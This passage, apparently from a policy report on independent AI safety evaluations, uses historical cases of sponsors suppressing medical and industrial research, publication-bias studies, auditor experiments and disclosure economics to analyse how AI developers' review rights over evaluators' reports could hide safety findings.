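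Kern drafted a report for a medical conference and gave Microfibres a copy. The company threatened legal action. He offered to withhold publication and delete certain material if the company would cooperate fully with the investigation, but it refused, and he stopped working as its consultant. His hospital then demanded that he not submit the findings, saying he had offended the company and had signed a confidentiality agreement. Microfibres donated to the hospital, and relatives of its owner sat on the hospital's corporation.

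Kern presented the findings anyway on 21 May 1997. That day Brown University (1997) declared its full support for his right to publish. A week later the presidents of the hospital and the university told him they would not renew his contract when it expired in 1999.

The agreement probably didn't apply to his report. MIT News' *MIT hosts AAAS colloquium examining secrecy in science* notes that he had signed it a year before the study began, for a visit about one patient. He told the Los Angeles Times that he never signed one as the company's consultant. The agreement was about manufacturing secrets, which don't include a count of sick workers. But it also protected "the materials used", and that clause is hard to reconcile with a report that those materials are making people ill. An AI evaluator who signs a broad confidentiality agreement before a first meeting could face the same problem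 later, on a different assignment.

The accounts of this case contain no detailed scientific objection from Microfibres. A Brown committee concluded that the company wanted to avoid bad publicity and protect its economic position. The committee also credited the company with a good-faith effort to fix the hazard, since Microfibres had hired another occupational physician and was still working with NIOSH.

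Kern's finding held up and mattered to workers well beyond Rhode Island, though caution about the cause would have been reasonable in 1997. Five of 88 employees at the company's Canadian plant had fallen ill in the early 1990s, and investigators suspected a fungus in the glue. Castellan, Eschenbacher and colleagues report in *Occupational Respiratory Disease in Nylon Flock Workers* that four more people at that plant became ill after the fungus had gone. They also describe a January 1998 meeting where specialists reviewed 20 cases from four plants. The pathologists agreed that the cases shared a distinctive kind of lung damage. Six patients had recovered and tried to return to their jobs, and all six relapsed.

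### Which rights worked, and what defeated them

| Case | What the sponsor relied on | From finding to publication | What helped the finding come out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong | Approval right, backed by a threat to sue | 1990 to 1997 | Newspaper coverage and pressure from the FDA |
| Olivieri | Confidentiality clause, perhaps from a different contract | 1996 to 1998, though patients and regulators heard earlier | The ethics board's instruction, then a journal |
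| Kahn | Possession of the final data, then a claim for damages | May 1999 to November 2000 | Interim data, a journal and the university |
| Kern | Confidentiality agreement from an earlier visit | Months, to May 1997 | Kern's refusal to withdraw and a medical society's conference |

Dong's contract was the only one of the four that plainly let the sponsor refuse publication, and her results took by far the longest to appear. Olivieri and Kern could argue, as Dong could not, that their agreements did not cover what they had found, and both went ahead despite the threats. The comparison is rough because Olivieri and Kern were also warning about harm to patients and workers, which made silence harder to defend than it was for Dong, whose study was about the price of equivalent drugs.

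Withholding the data would probably have stopped Kahn from publishing if his team had not already had the interim results. Readers still did not get the final data, which UCSF said could have revealed more about adverse reactions and about how patients responded to other HIV treatments. An AI evaluator who can work only on company laptops might not even have interim data to fall back on.

All four sponsors threatened or began legal action, and whether this stopped publication depended heavily on who would pay for the defence. UCSF left Dong to fight alone in 1995 but went to arbitration alongside Kahn five years later, partly because it believed Kahn's contract allowed publication. Wiggin and Dana took the opposite view, writing that the company had failed to stop the article "despite an agreement to the contrary". If the contract was that unclear, the university's willingness to defend Kahn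 mattered even more. A small nonprofit evaluator has no university to defend it, so even a weak claim for $10 million could ruin it.

Journals and conferences made findings public but did little for the researchers who had produced them. JAMA published Kahn's article but could not supply the missing data or stop the damages claim. Kern lost his post, and the hospital closed his occupational health programme. The Hospital for Sick Children dismissed Olivieri and reinstated her only after sustained pressure from faculty groups and health experts, the Los Angeles Times reported.

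Public bodies helped in a different way, because they did not depend on the sponsor's goodwill. Olivieri's ethics board gave her an instruction she could cite against Apotex's contract. NIOSH did its own investigation of the Rhode Island plant, so silencing Kern would not have kept the disease hidden for long. In Dong's case, this help came largely from the press, and no newspaper told the story until a year after she withdrew the article.

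These four cases are public because suppression eventually failed. A researcher who accepted a sponsor's refusal and never spoke to a reporter would have left no public trace, and Dong came close to doing that. The cases therefore can't show how often sponsors suppressed results. They also probably make journals, universities and newspapers look more protective than they were, because they exclude findings that stayed suppressed.

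## How does review bias a report, and by how much?

A suppressed finding leaves no dispute to study, so estimates of the damage have to come from other evidence. Review biases what the public knows when a company uses its rights differently depending on what the evaluator found. If a developer holds back every report for 30 days, readers get the same mixture of good and bad news, only later. But if it holds back only the embarrassing reports, the published record always looks better than the facts, a distortion medical researchers call publication bias.

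### How a finding gets lost or weakened

The simplest way for the company to hide the monitoring failure in the opening example from the public is to prevent publication, either by refusing approval or by withdrawing. This misleads readers even if no report contains anything false, because the reports they see come mostly from evaluations that went well.

Removing evidence selectively can make a report misleading even if every remaining sentence is true. Suppose the evaluator ran 20 tests of the monitor and it failed four. If the company deletes three of the failures because they describe confidential systems, readers see one failure in 17 tests, and the reported failure rate drops from 20% to 6%. If the company had removed the same proportion of successes and failures, the rate would have stayed the same. The length of the redacted passages is therefore a poor guide to the harm, which is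 why readers need a redaction statement.

Softening a report's wording does not change the evidence in it. A specialist can still find the four failed tests in an appendix, but most journalists, customers and legislators will read only the milder summary.

Delaying a report does harm when someone makes a decision before it comes out. Companies that sell bonds get agencies to rate how likely the companies are to repay. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* reports that companies often delayed less favourable ratings until after they had sold the bond, so the first buyers didn't have those ratings when they bought.

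A company can also bias a report before the evaluator has found anything, by narrowing the scope of the audit. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* argues that financial interests can influence research through the framing of the question and the way researchers carry out the study, even when the methods meet high standards.

Self-censorship happens before the company sees a draft, so no marked-up draft would record it. An evaluator who wants to be invited back may drop a finding that is hard to prove or choose a milder verb. METR's remark about the effect of working relationships on its judgement calls suggests that this pressure is real. Stronger review rights probably make it worse, since an evaluator who knows the company can block the whole report has a reason to cut one paragraph to save the rest.

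### Silent exit in numbers

Silent exit makes it hard to learn anything from the absence of a report. Suppose 400 of 1,000 companies have a serious safety problem. Evaluators audit 100 companies picked at random, 40 of which have a problem, and assess them all correctly. The 60 companies without a problem publish their reports. The other 40 withdraw, and the public never learns that they took part.

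Readers now see 60 reports, all favourable, although 40% of the audits found a serious problem. Of the 940 companies with no report, 400 have a serious problem: the 40 that withdrew and 360 that nobody audited. A company with no report therefore has a 43% chance of a serious problem, hardly more than the 40% a reader would have assumed before any audits.

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let p be the share of companies with a serious problem and a the chance that a company has had an audit. Every company with a problem is silent, whether or not it had an audit, and these make up a share p of the total. A sound company is silent only if nobody audited it, which adds (1 − p)(1 − a). The two shares sum to 1 − a + ap, so:

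P(problem given no report) = p / (1 − a + ap)

With p at 0.4, the formula gives these results.

| Chance that a company has had an audit (a) | Chance that a company with no report has a serious problem |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 57% |
| 0.9 | 87% |
| 1 | 100% |

The bottom row also applies to a single company whose audit the evaluator announced in advance. Readers know that this company had an audit, so a is 1, and a missing report can only mean a problem. On these assumptions, if a company uses the milder exit clause that Charnock and colleagues describe, which keeps the engagement public, readers lose the details of the problem but still know that one exists. After a silent exit they know neither, because they can't tell the 40 companies that withdrew from the 900 that never had an audit.

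In practice, companies with problems may refuse audits more often than sound ones do. This doesn't change the result, because companies with problems publish nothing whether or not they are audited, so only the audit rate among sound companies matters. Once most sound companies publish reports, not publishing one is a warning sign, even if no company with a problem ever agrees to an audit.

Innocent withdrawals matter more. Suppose half of favourable audits also end without a report, perhaps because the two sides cannot agree how to protect a trade secret. If an announced audit produces no report, the chance of a problem is then 57% instead of 100%. If only a tenth of favourable audits end that way, the chance is 87%. An announcement is therefore most useful when the evaluator is also allowed to tell the public why no report appeared.

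If evaluators sometimes miss problems, a company can hire several and publish only the favourable reports without disclosing the rest. If each evaluator has a 20% chance of missing a serious problem and their errors are independent, a company that hires three has a 49% chance of getting at least one clean report to publish. Readers therefore can't take that report at face value unless they know about the other two.

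Bond issuers have been able to choose which of their credit ratings investors see. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2015) models an issuer that buys ratings one at a time and decides which to disclose. If investors know that a rating exists, the issuer has to disclose it, because they would otherwise assume the worst. If the issuer's contacts with agencies are secret, it can disclose selectively. Investors in the model allow for this, but they still learn less about each project from the ratings, so some money goes to the wrong projects.

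The corporate bond market fits the model fairly well. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* found that agencies biased in a company's favor were more likely to rate its new bonds. The pattern was strongest for bonds with only one rating, and issuers of bonds with inflated ratings were more likely to default later.

### When silence gives a company away

Economists have long argued that silence can reveal bad news. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that buyers will expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to the product. Sanford Grossman made a similar argument the same year in an article on warranties.

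Suppose an evaluator has scored the safety of five companies at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. The public knows the five scores but not which company got which. If every company stays silent, the public assumes each one scored the average, 6. The companies with 10 and 8 therefore publish, because their scores are above that average. The remaining three average 4, so the company with a 6 publishes too. The last two average 3, so the company with a 4 publishes, and everyone can work out that the last company scored 2. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked perfectly, companies would gain nothing from the right to block a report.

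It depends on four demanding assumptions. Publishing must cost nothing, and readers must be able to trust what a company publishes, be suspicious when it publishes nothing, and know that it has a result to publish. In 1985 Ronald Dye dropped the last assumption. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) explains that in Dye's model some companies have no information and cannot prove it, so a company with bad news can pretend to be one of them. An AI developer that exits silently can hide bad news in the same way, and the formula above is a simple case of Dye's argument.

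A redaction right can have a similar effect inside a report. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), unravelling fails when the audience does not know how much evidence the company holds and the company cannot prove that it has no more. In one of the paper's models, a company has a set of good and bad results and may reveal any selection of them. Readers of a redacted report are in the same position as that audience if they do not know how many findings the draft contained.

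Publishing a report can cost a company money if it reveals trade secrets. Bertomeu and colleagues assume that each company knows its own cost of disclosure and that outsiders can only guess it. In their model, a company publishes if the value of its news, minus that cost, is at least the value the public assigns to companies that stay silent. A developer might therefore block a fairly good report to protect valuable secrets, and a developer with a bad report can claim to have done the same. This is a strong argument for letting companies redact secrets instead of blocking the whole report, since companies that can redact have fewer innocent explanations for silence.

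Bertomeu and colleagues also fitted their model to companies' own earnings forecasts and found a substantial number of negative surprises. Companies sometimes publish bad news voluntarily, so assuming they never do is too pessimistic for finance, and perhaps for AI.

Some theorists suggest that openness about testing can replace a duty to publish. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) summarises a result by Gentzkow and Kamenica, in which a disclosure requirement never changes the possible outcomes if the company gathers its evidence openly and can prove what it found. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) finds that a company's freedom to run and report extra tests matters only if the audience is unsure how many it could run. I would not base a policy on these results alone, because they assume that the audience notices every missing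 report and draws the right conclusion. Announcing a test would do little if nobody remembered the announcement six months later.

### What happened to unfavourable drug trials

No experiment has given some sponsors a right to review reports and denied it to others, and the comparison by Kasenda and colleagues included too few unrestricted trials to show whether review biases reports, or by how much. The available estimates come from studies of selective publication, funding and auditors' incentives, where a review clause is at most one of several causes of bias.

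The best measurements of publication bias use the FDA's files. Companies must register with the agency every trial they intend to use to support an application, specify in advance how they will measure the result, and later submit the data. The files therefore include trials that never appeared in a journal. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared the files with journal articles for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*.

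The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published in journals. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Only three of these were published as such, and 22 were never published. The remaining 11 were published in articles that, in the researchers' opinion, conveyed a positive result. A doctor who read every article would have seen positive results in 94% of the published trials, while the FDA had judged 51% of all the trials positive.

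Turner and colleagues also measured how much the drugs seemed to help, using the difference between drug and placebo in standard deviations. The average was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, which is 32% higher. The exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69% for individual drugs. Every drug still beat placebo, so the bias inflated a real benefit.

Their figures also show roughly how much of the gap came from missing trials and how much from misleading articles. If readers had seen the FDA's data for only the published trials, the average would have been 0.37, so missing trials account for about 0.06 of the gap and the way articles reported the published trials for about 0.04. A rule that guaranteed publication but let sponsors shape the text would have left a good part of the exaggeration.

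*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* added 31 trials of newer antidepressants, bringing the total to 105, and distinguished the routes of bias in more detail. The FDA had judged 52 of the 105 trials negative or questionable.

| What happened to the 52 unfavourable trials | Trials |
|---|---|
| No publication | 27 |
| Article omitted unfavourable outcomes or swapped main and secondary ones | 10 |
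| Article kept the result, but its abstract presented the treatment as effective | 5 |
| Article had neither problem | 10 |

Turner and colleagues had counted 11 misleading articles among the older trials alone, so the two teams must have classified some articles differently. In both studies, though, most of the unfavourable trials either went unpublished or were published in articles that made the results look better.

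Neither comparison shows who was responsible. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether sponsors and authors had failed to submit articles or journals had rejected them. They also left out articles that covered several trials, so they probably counted some published trials as unpublished. The 32% is an estimate of publication bias from all causes in one class of drugs, and a sponsor's right to block an article may have caused much of it or very little.

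### Is the problem the money or the control?

Studies of sponsorship cover far more trials, but more causes could explain their results. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* covers 75 papers on drug and device studies. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to have favourable results on whether the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to have favourable conclusions. If 50 of every 100 independent studies had favourable results, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Cochrane rated the evidence as moderate in quality for results and low for conclusions.

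Conclusions in sponsored studies also agreed with the results less often, at 0.83 times the rate in other studies. Softened wording would produce this mismatch, but the estimate comes from only six papers. The reviewers had four papers on harms, the closest match to an AI safety finding, and could not tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

Poor methods do not seem to explain the gap. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on the standard checks of method, and better on blinding, which keeps people in a trial from knowing who receives which treatment. Sponsors may instead get favourable results by choosing questions whose answers they expect to suit them, which they could do without editing any manuscripts.

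*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials with only company funding, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. Results also favoured the sponsor in 91% of trials with a company employee among the authors, compared with 79% of those without one. Companies may have influenced those results, or they may have kept the most promising trials for themselves.

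*Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to separating the effect of funding from the effect of the funder's control. It combined eight studies, covering 2,725 trials, that compared treatment effects within groups of similar trials. The studies of commercial funding as such showed no clear exaggeration. In the studies that looked at trials with a high risk of funder influence, the treatment effect was exaggerated by 12% on average, with a plausible range of 3% to 21%.

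This suggests that an evaluator can take a company's money without much bias if the company stays out of the work. But influence here includes design, conduct and analysis as well as reporting, so the 12% doesn't isolate the effect of review clauses either. The result also differs from earlier findings, and Nejstgaard and colleagues call for confirmation.

### What researchers say about their funders

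Surveys of researchers give more direct evidence of what funders did with a draft. In *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021) surveyed researchers on trials that aimed to improve diet, exercise, sexual health, smoking or substance use. Of the 98 who answered the relevant questions, 18 reported at least one of seven kinds of interference. Nine said the funder had been reluctant to see unfavourable results published, six said it had asked them to alter their conclusions, five said it had delayed the findings until a better time, and three said it had asked them to leave findings out.

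There were 208 eligible trials, and half of their authors did not respond. The true rate of interference could be anywhere from 9%, if none of the non-respondents had experienced it, to 59%, if all of them had. The survey also included only published trials, so it missed any that a funder had blocked completely. On the other hand, McCrabb and colleagues did not ask what "reluctance" involved, and some funders may have only expressed disappointment.

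Much of the reported interference came from governments. Among researchers funded by government agencies whose main job was not research, 28% reported interference, as did 19% of those funded by dedicated public research agencies. Nobody with purely industry funding reported any, but that group was small, and the differences between funders could be due to chance. The survey is therefore not evidence that companies interfere less than governments, but it suggests that public funding alone doesn't protect a report.

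McCrabb and colleagues cite a survey in which 21% of Australian public health researchers said a government funder had suppressed their work in the previous five and a half years. They also cite an inquiry by Stephen Sedley, a former British judge, who found that Parliament had made a critical decision on minimum alcohol prices without key findings that the Department of Health had deliberately delayed. An official AI institute could face similar pressure to suppress or delay findings that embarrassed its own government.

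### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

The strongest causal evidence comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Plants there with high pollution potential must submit a yearly audit to the state regulator, and they choose and pay the auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change that arrangement for a random half of the eligible plants in two regions. After they removed plants that turned out to be ineligible, 473 remained in the study.

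The old system produced badly distorted reports. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, while independent engineers who repeated the measurements found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements. Rules that limited an auditor to three consecutive years at a plant and threatened cheats with the loss of their licence had not prevented this.

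Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers rechecked a random fifth of the readings, and in the second year more accurate auditors earned more. Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so better firms alone don't explain the improvement. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution.

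Plants were assigned to the new system at random, so the reform as a whole must have caused the change, but we can't tell from the experiment how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but every auditor in the new system became eligible for it at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, rechecking alone would be weak if plants could still choose auditors with a reputation for leniency.

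The Gujarat experiment did not test a right to edit or block reports. Plants in the old system hardly needed one, because they could choose an auditor who would write what they wanted. An AI company that gave up its right to approve reports but chose which auditors to invite back might still receive lenient reports. The size of the effect would probably differ for AI audits, since the Gujarat auditors competed on price for routine work, whereas AI evaluators often have scientific reputations to lose. AI findings are also harder to recheck than chimney emissions, especially once the developer has changed the system.

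The reform made reports more honest but made no clear difference to whether plants filed one at all. Under the new system, 70% filed each year, compared with 74% in the first year and 64% in the second under the old one. Some of the plants that didn't file had closed or disputed that the rules applied to them, and others chose to risk a penalty.

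## Which reforms reduced suppression, and which did not?

The Gujarat reform stopped factories from choosing their own auditors. Medical reformers mostly let sponsors continue to choose and pay their investigators, but tried to make it visible when results were missing or to penalize sponsors for hiding them.

| Reform | What it made visible | Who enforced it | What refusal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
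| Journal editors' statement, 2001 | The sponsor's role in the study | Editors, article by article | Publication in a leading journal |
| Journal editors' registration rule, 2004–05 | The trial's existence and what it would measure | Editors, by checking a public register | Publication in a leading journal |
| US reporting law, 2007 | The main results, with or without an article | The FDA | Fines, at least on paper |
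| World Health Organization (WHO) statement, 2015 | The methods and results of every trial | Nobody | Criticism |
| University contract policies | Nothing, to outsiders | Each university's contracts office | Access to that university's investigators |

### The editors' refusal to publish

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose members include JAMA, the Lancet and the New England Journal of Medicine, acted first. Its 2001 statement, available as ICMJE's *Sponsorship, Authorship, and Accountability* (2007), cited Kahn's Remune trial as a recent example of the problem. According to the editors, investigators accepted bad terms because they expected the sponsor to find someone else if they objected. Contract research organisations, private firms that run trials for a fee, already received 60% of drug companies' research grants in the United States in 2000.

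The editors said they would "not review or publish" studies run under conditions that gave the sponsor sole control of the data or let it withhold publication. They accepted a sponsor's right to review a manuscript for a fixed period, such as 30 to 60 days, so that the sponsor could apply for patents. Many would also ask the responsible author to sign a statement confirming that they had access to the data and controlled the decision to publish.

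The formal rule printed below the statement was weaker. Under it, editors "may choose not to consider" an article if the sponsor had asserted control over publication, and they were encouraged but not required to look at the contract. An editor who relies on the author's signature will learn of a veto only if the author admits to it.

A journal's refusal to publish is also a poor penalty for suppression, because a sponsor that wants to hide a result loses nothing by it. The threat can work only because sponsors sign contracts before they know the results. A company that hopes to publish a success in the Lancet must therefore also give up its veto over publishing a failure, provided that the editors check.

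Danish contracts did not obviously improve, since sponsors' ownership and approval rights were at least as common in the 2004 protocols as in those from a decade earlier. These samples are small and come from one country, and the statement may have had more effect elsewhere. The statement also did not prevent company employees from co-authoring articles, and they continued to do so for most company-funded trials in leading journals.

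### Registration before the first patient

In September 2004 the ICMJE went further, announcing in *Clinical Trial Registration* that its 11 member journals would consider a trial only if it had been entered in a free public register before the first patient enrolled. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005, and trials already under way had until 13 September that year to register. Early safety trials were exempt. Each entry had to state the funder, the hypothesis, the planned number of patients and the trial's outcomes, which are the measurements used to decide whether the treatment worked. The most important is called the primary outcome.

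A sponsor that registers a trial before anyone knows the result can't register only its successes. Readers can treat a missing article as a warning, just as they can treat a missing report from an announced audit. They can also check whether a published article reports the outcome that the investigators promised to measure.

Companies largely went along with the journals' registration requirement, although the editors had expected sponsors to complain about bureaucratic delay and about competitors reading their plans. BioCentury's *Journals to require trial registration* (2004) reported that the US drug industry's association was about to launch its own trials database. Turner and colleagues reported that registrations rose by 73% within five months in 2005.

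Some companies registered their trials without naming the drug. *Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005) described entries that listed it only as "investigational drug", so nobody could find the trial by searching for the product. The journal editors adopted a 20-item list drawn up through the WHO and warned that they would treat blank or uninformative fields as inadequate registration.

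### Did results change once trials were registered?

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

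Registration could have caused this drop by stopping investigators from choosing their primary outcome after seeing the data. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. If the investigators had been free to make that measure the primary outcome, nearly half of the later trials could have looked like successes.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. Tougher comparisons don't account for the change, because the later trials compared the treatment with a placebo about as often as the earlier ones (64% against 60%). Companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have pushed the results towards benefit if it had any effect. Two explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for new treatments to help. The institute was also directly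 involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones.

The dates also make it hard to credit registration with the whole fall from 57% to 8%. The register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, and 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before then, so their investigators could not have registered them at the outset. Registration may still have stopped investigators from switching outcomes later. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design can't establish a cause. Their study also provides little evidence about suppression by sponsors, since a government institute funded the trials and most of the large ones reached publication.

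Comparisons of registered and unregistered trials from the same period have produced conflicting results. In *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration*, 31 of 35 unregistered trials (89%) favoured the treatment, compared with 251 of 390 registered ones (64%). But *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs were at least as likely as unregistered ones to favour the drug. This may be because sponsors registered their most promising trials early. Investigators who register may also be more careful in other ways, so the first comparison does not isolate the effect of registration.

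### Outcomes that changed after registration

Somebody has to compare the register with the article to detect a switched outcome. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, did this for all 67 trials that five leading journals published during six weeks in late 2015. They took the outcomes specified before each trial began from its protocol if that was public, and otherwise from the register. Investigators may have good reasons to change an outcome, so the researchers counted a change as correct reporting if the article disclosed it.

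The articles correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. Each article contained an average of 5.4 new outcomes that it did not identify as new. The researchers sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 articles with discrepancies, and the journals published 23 of the letters. JAMA and the New England Journal rejected every letter they received. The Lancet published 80% of its letters, after an average delay of 150 days.

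The editors' replies show why registration alone had not stopped the practice. The New England Journal's editors said readers could compare the documents themselves, which took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial. JAMA's editors said inaccurate registrations were more of an issue for the people running the registers. Both journals' editors cited lack of space, although the articles they published included unplanned outcomes.

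Editors at the Annals of Internal Medicine argued more convincingly that an outcome chosen in advance can turn out to be a poor one. Many of the discrepancies may have been harmless, and Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether any affected patients. An earlier review they cite is more worrying. In the median study of the 27 it covered, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in the primary outcome. Eight of the studies checked the direction of the changes and found that they favoured statistically significant results in half the trials.

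Registration made outcome switching detectable, but the journals that required registration often failed to act on the switching it revealed. An evaluator's published test plan would have the same weakness if nobody compared it with the final report.

### Laws that require results

In the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, the US Congress required the sponsor of a covered trial to post its results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the last measurement of the primary outcome. A sponsor that can veto a journal article about the trial therefore still has a legal duty to publish the main numbers.

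For a decade, disagreement over which trials the law covered made compliance hard to assess. A detailed regulation, the Final Rule, settled the question from 2017, and the first results under it were due in January 2018. In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked every trial they could identify whose results were due by September 2019. Of these 4,209 trials, 41% had results submitted on time and 64% had results submitted on time or late, while 1,523 had none. The on-time share had not improved since July 2018.

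Older studies had found lower rates. One from 2015 found that 13% of trials were reported within 12 months, but it included some trials that the law did not cover, so the real improvement was probably smaller than the difference in rates.

After adjusting for other differences between the trials, DeVito and colleagues found that companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and hospitals. Trials sponsored by the US government had the worst record, with 31% reported on time. The most experienced sponsors did far better than the least experienced, which suggests that much of the missing evidence was due to neglect or a shortage of staff, not to sponsors hiding bad news. However, overdue company trials were more likely than other overdue trials to stay unreported. Some of those delays may have been deliberate, but DeVito and colleagues did not examine whether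 the missing results were unfavourable.

The European Union has a similar 12-month rule for reporting the results of drug trials. Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues (2018), in *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register*, studied 7,274 trials on the European register and found that companies were again more likely to report, as were sponsors with many trials. They also built an online tool that ranks sponsors by compliance.

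In a 2015 statement, the WHO called for the methods and results of all trials to be public. Goldacre (2015), in *How to Get All Trials Reported*, welcomed the statement because it gave doctors and campaigners an unambiguous standard to cite. Without enforcement, the statement seems to have changed little at universities. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that only 26 of the universities' trials (1.6%) had met the WHO's best practice by October 2020. Nearly all of the trials without results on ClinicalTrials.gov had no legal duty to post them there.

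The American law has penalties, but the FDA has used them sparingly. According to the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on enforcement, the agency first sends a Pre-Notice letter asking the sponsor to correct the problem voluntarily, and can issue a formal Notice of Noncompliance if the sponsor does not. A sponsor that still hasn't complied after 30 days faces fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to FDA slides, and may also face prosecution or action over its grants.

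When the campaign group UAEM (Universities Allied for Essential Medicines) reviewed this record, the FDA had issued five Notices and had never imposed a fine. UAEM found that the Notices usually worked. According to the agency's reply (FDA, 2024), the group also petitioned the FDA to publish the Pre-Notices so that sponsors would face public attention earlier. The agency is still sending formal letters. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reported that Duchesnay and Addex received them in October 2026.

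The FDA does not publish a compliance rate. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at Oxford University tracks it instead in *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, last updated in November 2026. Recent research on compliance often covers older trials. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, published in December 2025, followed 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Investigators had registered 64% in advance and posted results on the register for 46%. But 81% had results available somewhere within five years, counting articles, abstracts and posters, so an empty register entry often does not mean the result is lost.

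Compliance seems better when a regulator assigns a study to a particular company. After approving a drug, the FDA may order the company to study it further, or the company may commit to doing so. According to *Study*, a July 2026 news report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, researchers found that companies had completed these studies for nearly nine in ten drugs and had published the vast majority of the results.

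### Antidepressants after the reforms

The best evidence that suppression itself declined comes from a repeat of the antidepressant study. In 2022 Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files with journal articles for 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had judged 15 of the trials negative, and journal articles reported seven of those as negative (47%). For the older drugs, articles reported four of 37 negative trials as negative (11%), by the 2022 paper's count, which differs slightly from the original study's.

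The exaggeration of the drugs' benefit halved, from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations. As a share of the true effect, it fell from about a third to about a fifth. In an analysis restricted to doses the FDA had clearly approved, it disappeared. Journals published all the trials of the two newest drugs, including five negative ones, in agreement with the FDA.

Six of the other eight negative trials were never published. The sponsor combined the remaining two in a single article, which used a different method of handling patients who dropped out and presented the pooled result as positive.

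Turner and colleagues also list each trial's registry number, if it had one. Of the eight negative trials with a number, six were reported accurately in journals, compared with one of the seven without. All six unpublished trials lacked a number. Registration may have made trials harder to hide, or companies may have registered the trials they meant to publish because journals required it. Five of the six unpublished trials tested the same drug, vilazodone, so one company's decisions account for most of the difference.

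Turner and colleagues note that reporting might have improved without the new rules, because antidepressants had also attracted lawsuits, critical research and a public scorecard of company transparency. The newer trials were also about three times as large, with a median of 440 patients, and a large trial is harder to leave unreported. I think registration and the reporting law probably helped, because they addressed the specific ways trials had gone unreported, but nobody can say how much of the improvement they caused.

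### Did sponsors walk away from stricter terms?

The evidence on withdrawal is limited. The closest thing to a test is a rule that JAMA introduced on its own in July 2005, which required an academic statistician to analyse company-sponsored trials independently. The rule reduced companies' control over the analysis but did not remove an approval right. There were rumours that companies would boycott the journal.

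*JAMA Published Fewer Industry-Funded Studies after Introducing a Requirement* (Wager, Mhaskar and colleagues, 2010) counted the trials with any company funding or supplies that JAMA and two rival journals published in the three years before the requirement and the three years after.

| Journal | Company-backed trials before | Company-backed trials after |
|---|---|---|
| JAMA | 107 of 178 (60%) | 63 of 133 (47%) |
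| New England Journal of Medicine | 155 of 258 (60%) | 196 of 276 (71%) |
| Lancet | 106 of 199 (53%) | 129 of 210 (61%) |

JAMA published 44 fewer company-backed trials under the rule, while its two rivals published 64 more. Wager and colleagues think companies most likely sent their articles elsewhere. If so, the rule moved company trials to other journals without making them more independent, since the three journals together published slightly more of them than before. JAMA dropped the rule in 2013, and no other major journal had adopted it.

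A boycott doesn't fully explain the decline, though. Trials paid for entirely by companies fell only from 49 to 39. Trials that companies had funded jointly with others fell more steeply, from 23 to 5, as did trials they had only supplied, from 35 to 19. Academics usually analysed those two kinds of trial already, so the rule should have made little difference to them. JAMA could not tell Wager and colleagues how many submissions it had received or accepted by type of funder, so it is unclear whether companies stopped submitting or editors rejected more.

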